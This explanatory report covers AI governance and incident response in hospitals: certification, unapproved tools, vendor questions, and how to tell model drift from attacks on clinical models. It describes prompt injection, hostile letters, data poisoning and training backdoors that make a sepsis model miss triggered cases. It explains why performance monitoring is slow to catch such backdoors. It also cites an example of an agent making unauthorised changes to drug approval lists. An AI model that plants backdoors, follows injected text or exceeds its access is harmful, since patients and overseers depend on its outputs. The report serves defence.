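Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced on 29 July that it had earned the first Joint Commission AI certification, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. Applicants must already protect their data and monitor quality. The Hackensack Meridian executives' account in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* suggests that surveyors were interested in how the health system protected patient data. Its contracts stop vendors from using that data for their own benefit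 unless they can show how sharing it would improve care. This is a good privacy safeguard, but it does little to stop an outsider from manipulating an AI tool's answers.

Radiology departments will also be able to seek accreditation from the American College of Radiology, which is starting a programme that covers how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Specialists in one field could ask more precise questions than a general surveyor, such as whether a department checks that scans are unaltered before software reads them. The pilots may show whether they ask such questions in practice.

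### Tools that nobody approved

All of this assumes the hospital knows which tools it has. In a survey by the security vendor Paubox, seven in ten health care leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security staff. According to Help Net Security's *Healthcare can’t govern the AI tools it hasn’t found yet*, these were scripts and connections that staff had made with AI coding assistants. Nearly nine in ten respondents said that security or compliance staff always or usually reviewed such code before use. Both answers can be true because reviewers see only the code that staff submit.

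Paubox has products to sell, and the survey didn't establish whether the reviewed code was any safer. But 93 percent of respondents said real patient information reaches the coding assistants at least some of the time. In those cases, the data leaves the hospital before there is a finished tool to review. Paubox recommends building and testing only with synthetic data and enforcing that rule in the software, since staff training alone hasn't stopped the use of real data.

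HSCC's third-party guide doesn't fully cover these tools, because it excludes AI applications that a hospital develops itself and AI that individual staff use only for personal productivity. A nurse's home-made script for sorting referrals could fall into the first category even if nobody at the hospital considers it software development. The hospital needs a separate rule for such scripts, but only half of Paubox's respondents had a written policy in place for coding assistants.

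The guide suggests that staff find hidden tools by watching network traffic for connections to known AI services, checking for programs that use unusual amounts of computing power, and comparing the hospital's device inventory with FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. These methods would miss a doctor who types a patient's history into a chatbot on her own phone over a mobile connection. They can also produce false alarms, since an approved tool may contact the same service as an unapproved one.

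Some unapproved AI arrives through an approved supplier. HSCC notes that new AI features were switched on in record systems and added to medical devices through updates without triggering a new review. Its sample policy keeps such features off until the committee has reviewed them. Staff should recheck security settings after every update, because an update can reset them to their defaults.

### The burden on small hospitals

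HSCC's full vendor questionnaire has 69 questions. A rural hospital with 12 AI tools that sent it to every vendor would receive 828 answers. At five minutes each, reading them would take 69 hours, not counting the time needed to check whether they were true. HSCC therefore recommends a shorter set of essential questions for small organisations. *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission also designed its certification to work for small rural clinics. The first system to earn it has 18 hospitals, so it has not yet been shown to work for small clinics.

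Vendors could reduce the work by each commissioning one independent test and sending the report to every customer. Regulators are unlikely to require this soon for tools that medical device law doesn't cover, so large hospital systems will have to be the first to ask for it.

A small hospital can begin by asking the vendor four questions. Which foundation model does the tool use, and who hosts it? What happened when independent testers attacked this version? Can anyone change the model without telling the hospital? Who can the hospital call if the tool goes wrong at night? A vendor that has already answered these questions for an 18-hospital system can send the same answers to a 20-bed hospital.

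## How is an attack on a clinical model told apart from ordinary failure, and what happens next?

A clinical tool may start giving worse answers because the patient population has changed, a data feed has broken, the vendor has sent a bad update, or someone has attacked the model. A hospital can seldom tell which at first, so it needs a response that protects patients in every case.

### One symptom, several causes

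In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from a sepsis model made by the health record company Epic, after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients but 43 percent more alerts. The likely explanation is that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, but someone who saw only the alert counts could reasonably have suspected tampering.

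Less dramatic events can also degrade a model. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, mentions new scanners and updated disease definitions. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* mentions laboratory instruments that produce different values from the ones they replaced.

A model's performance can fall even when the model hasn't changed. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for a few hours. When researchers simulated muting for a newer version of Epic's model, its AUC (here, the chance that a patient with sepsis ranks above one without) fell to 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* suggests that muting after early false alarms had suppressed later, correct alerts.

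Ordinary failure is the better first guess, because it is common and nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on a clinical tool in routine use. But a team that assumes drift and retrains the model may destroy the evidence of an attack. It is safer to first run a saved set of old cases directly through the model and compare its answers with those it gave when it was working.

| Cause | Same answers on the old cases? | Where to look next |
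|---|---|---|
| Drift | Yes | Gradual changes in patients, equipment or practice |
| Broken data feed | Yes | Missing, late or wrongly scaled inputs, often from a single date |
| Bad update | Often not | The version number and the vendor's release notes |
| Tampering with the model file | Often not | A hash that matches no version the vendor released |
| Hostile letter or altered scan | Yes | The document or image itself |
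| Backdoor from training | Yes | Possibly nothing, until someone finds the trigger |

This comparison narrows the search but can't establish intent. An intruder who changes the units in a laboratory feed produces the same wrong numbers as an engineer who changes them by mistake. Access logs may show which of them made the change.

### HSCC's six categories

HSCC divides AI incidents into six categories in its playbook template. It gives signals and an example for each.

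| Category | Signals | HSCC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure | Lower accuracy, an unusual number of alerts, a jump in clinician overrides | A sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60 |
| Model compromise | Unexplained changes in output patterns, signs of an attack in the logs | Prompt injection makes a chatbot give harmful advice |
| Data poisoning | Data integrity alerts, odd patterns in the data, a break-in at an upstream source | A corrupted laboratory feed makes a diagnostic tool less accurate |
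| Privacy breach | Patient data in outputs, unauthorised transfers, attempts to extract data | A language model repeats identifiers from its training data |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | Access to records without permission, unapproved orders, privilege escalation | An insurance approval agent changes the list of approved drugs |
| Supply chain compromise | A vendor's warning, a published vulnerability, a threat intelligence alert | A flaw in one foundation model affects four clinical applications |

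The categories overlap because HSCC counts corrupted live data, as well as corrupted training data, as poisoning. A faulty laboratory feed could be model failure if a cable came loose or data poisoning if someone interfered with it, so the first label should be provisional. The template also leaves each hospital to decide how large a fall in accuracy is worrying, giving the figure only as "X%". *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends two thresholds, one that triggers a warning and one that stops the tool.

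Clinician overrides are a weak sign of an attack for some tools. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that most alerts would still be false alarms after an eight-hour silencing period. If nurses dismiss nine alerts in ten during a normal week, an attack can raise the override rate only slightly. An attack that suppresses alerts would not raise it at all, because nurses cannot override alerts they do not receive.

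Someone therefore has to check patients the tool did not flag. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays labelled normal by software, because reports of adverse events are unlikely to be enough. For a sepsis tool, a nurse or doctor could review a random sample of patients who had no alert.

### How many cases reveal a fault?

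A sepsis model's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that it flags. In HSCC's example, this falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The number of confirmed sepsis cases a hospital needs to detect the fall is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ is the new one. The formula is a normal approximation, which treats the observed detection rate as if it followed a bell curve. The 1.96 gives a two-sided test a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall (its power). With p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.60, n is 19.8, so about 20 cases are enough.

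The approximation is slightly optimistic for so few cases. An exact test would raise the alarm if the model flagged 13 or fewer of the 20, and would detect the fall about 75 percent of the time.

Now suppose an attacker planted a backdoor during training. It makes the model miss every sepsis case that carries a trigger, and a random 2 percent of sepsis cases carry it. The model still flags 85 percent of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is 0.98 × 0.85, or 0.833.

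| | Broad failure | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| New sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.833 |
| Confirmed cases needed | About 20 | About 3,550 |
| Time at ten cases a week | Two weeks | Nearly seven years |

By then, about 71 patients with the trigger would have had sepsis, and a sound model would have flagged about 60 of them. Performance monitoring finds broad failure far sooner than it finds a targeted attack.

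Reporting results separately for smaller groups of patients can help reveal an attack if the trigger matches something in the record. A sound model would miss three cases in a row only about 0.3 percent of the time, so three misses among three patients with the same unusual code would be suspicious. But if staff searched 1,000 such groups, they would expect about three to look equally bad by chance. They can treat such a result as a lead and test it on new cases.

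The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows who had sepsis. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment at one large organisation. Confirmed outcomes arrived too late to give an early warning, but missing inputs and late data provided one. Monitoring these signals takes few resources and should catch many broken feeds. It would not reveal a backdoor or a hostile letter, because the data can still arrive complete and on time.

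### Save the evidence, then contain the tool

HSCC wants hospitals to preserve the model's parameters, settings and logs before anyone tries to repair it. For a language model, staff also need to keep the standing instructions, the request, any documents the tool retrieved and the original letter. The same request may produce a different summary the next day, so a screenshot of the bad summary is not enough to reconstruct what happened.

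This is easier if the hospital has prepared. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that each clinical release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software behind it. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital may be unable to copy it, so it should ask the vendor to keep the exact version.

Preserving evidence should not delay protection, because staff can block access to a dangerous tool immediately without deleting or restarting it. They can then change any passwords or keys the attacker may have obtained, isolate the affected data feeds and check other products that share the same components. Sometimes a narrower measure is enough. If there is no sign that the model itself has changed, the cardiology clinic could stop its summariser from reading outside letters but keep using it for notes by its own doctors.

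HSCC requires more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of an off switch. This makes sense because an attacker could harm patients by switching off a tool that a ward depends on. But it also means a hospital with only one authorised manager on duty at 3 a.m. can't use the switch in such cases, so each approver needs a deputy whom the night staff can reach.

### When switching it off does harm

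A model with a sensitivity of 0.60 still flags 60 of every 100 patients with sepsis. If nurses on their own would notice only 50 of them in time, switching the model off would delay treatment for at least ten. Leaving it on is also risky, because nurses who think it catches 85 of every 100 may look less carefully at patients without an alert. If the fault is broad and well understood, the hospital might keep the alerts on, tell staff about the problem and add manual checks, but that would be a poor choice if an attacker could still change the model.

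Hospitals could switch off some tools and lose little. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the first version of Epic's model lacked meaningful sensitivity in two county emergency departments. A hospital that has tested its model on its own patients will know whether it can do without it.

Each clinical tool needs a manual procedure, which HSCC says staff should test at least once a year. For sepsis, nurses might check vital signs more often and score them on paper. HSCC warns of "skill atrophy", in which staff lose the ability to do a job because software has done it for years. Nurses who joined after the model was introduced may never have screened patients for sepsis by hand.

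The hospital also needs enough staff to run the manual procedure. If the clinic receives 20,000 letters a year and each takes an extra five minutes to read without a summary, the procedure needs about 32 hours of a doctor's time every week. That is manageable for a day but not for a month. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* reports that hospitals hit by ransomware end up relying for weeks on paper procedures they designed for hours. An outage can also spread to other systems. In HSCC's example, the failure of a triage agent also disrupts the agents that manage beds and staffing.

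### Finding the affected patients

The hospital then has to work out which patients and decisions the fault affected. The search starts from the last time the tool was known to work, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem.

The size of this search depends on the cause. If one hostile letter corrupted one summary, staff can search the archive for the same passage and may finish in an afternoon. If a bad update had been omitting drugs from summaries for six weeks, the clinic would have about 2,300 summaries to check, which would take about 190 hours at five minutes each. The clinic should start with patients who take blood thinners and have a procedure booked, and warn their doctors before checking everyone else.

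Missed sepsis is harder to trace, because there is no alert to look up. If the hospital has the original inputs and a clean version of the model, it can run the inputs through the clean version and list the patients whose results differ. Otherwise, staff have to start from diagnoses, transfers to intensive care and deaths.

Staff also need to correct the records. A false summary may already have affected a prescription, a letter to another clinic and the next doctor's notes. Deleting the original summary does not correct any of these, and restoring the whole record system to an earlier date would also erase genuine entries.

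### Who has to be told?

HSCC tells hospitals to check four sets of reporting rules: HIPAA's breach notification rule, FDA's rules on medical device reports, the federal law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and state breach laws. Privacy and legal staff should start this early, because a duty to report may arise before the technical investigation ends.

An attack can harm a patient without clearly triggering privacy rules. If the clinic's summariser omits a blood thinner but reveals no data, there may be no privacy breach, and the summariser is probably not a medical device. The doctor still needs to know immediately, and HSCC lists notifying the patient among the urgent clinical steps to consider.

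The vendor needs to know too, since other customers may have the same fault. Vendors' own warnings may be slow. Where a law or contract requires notice of a compromised or poisoned model, HSCC's governance guide allows up to 72 hours, while its sample contract allows two hours for a critical incident.

### A backup can contain the attack

After a ransomware attack, a hospital can often restore files from before the break-in, but it may never have had a clean version of a poisoned model. Suppose an attacker tampers with training data in January, the vendor trains the model in March and the hospital installs it in April. If someone finds the backdoor in October, every backup the hospital has made of the model contains it.

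A matching hash wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the hospital saved the copy. A useful backup also needs a record of the training data, so that the vendor can find a version from before the tampering or retrain on clean data.

Retraining too early can make things worse, because the new training set may include records from the incident and the model may learn from the corrupted data again. *PRIME 2.0* recommends finding the precise cause first and then repeating all the tests done before the original deployment.

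Before a tool returns to use, HSCC requires the hospital to find and fix the root cause, and to test the model against its original benchmarks and on data representative of the incident period. Finding and fixing the cause matters most for a backdoor, since the poisoned model could pass the original benchmarks again. This may also be the hardest requirement to meet, because a hospital whose vendor hosts the model has to rely on the vendor's investigation or replace the product.

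### People and practice

An ordinary cyber incident involves more than the IT department. The *Cyber Disruption Toolkit* (2024) from GNYHA, a New York hospital association, lists IT, clinical teams, emergency management, administration, public affairs, legal, risk management, finance and security. For AI incidents, HSCC puts the security chief in command and adds leads for clinical safety, AI technology, privacy, legal, communications and vendors.

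The main addition is the AI technical lead, who has to judge whether a change in the model's answers looks like drift, a faulty update or tampering. A small hospital may have nobody who can do this and should arrange help in advance from its vendor or a larger health system. The clinical safety lead's job also changes. In a ransomware attack, clinicians mostly work around systems that have visibly stopped, but when a model may have been attacked, they have to decide whether a tool that still runs is safer on or off. The security chief shouldn't make that decision alone. HSCC's list leaves out emergency management and finance, which the hospital would need if manual work lasted for weeks.

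The Michigan pause shows that a hospital can switch off a clinical model in a real emergency. It gives little evidence about the effect on patients, because Wong and colleagues counted alerts and didn't measure what happened after the pause. The pause was also a response to too many alerts, which nurses notice quickly, rather than to missing ones.

HSCC recommends that hospitals hold an exercise at least once a year and cover each of the six categories every two years, so a hospital that holds one exercise a year would have to cover three categories in each. HSCC accepts tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers realistic simulations more useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*.

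A hospital could practise working without a sepsis model by hiding its alerts from one ward for a shift, while a separate team watched the alerts and stepped in if a patient was at risk. The exercise would show whether nurses can find the paper forms, how long it takes to screen the ward, and whether anyone answers the phone number for switching the tool off. One shift would include too few sepsis cases to measure how many the nurses miss.
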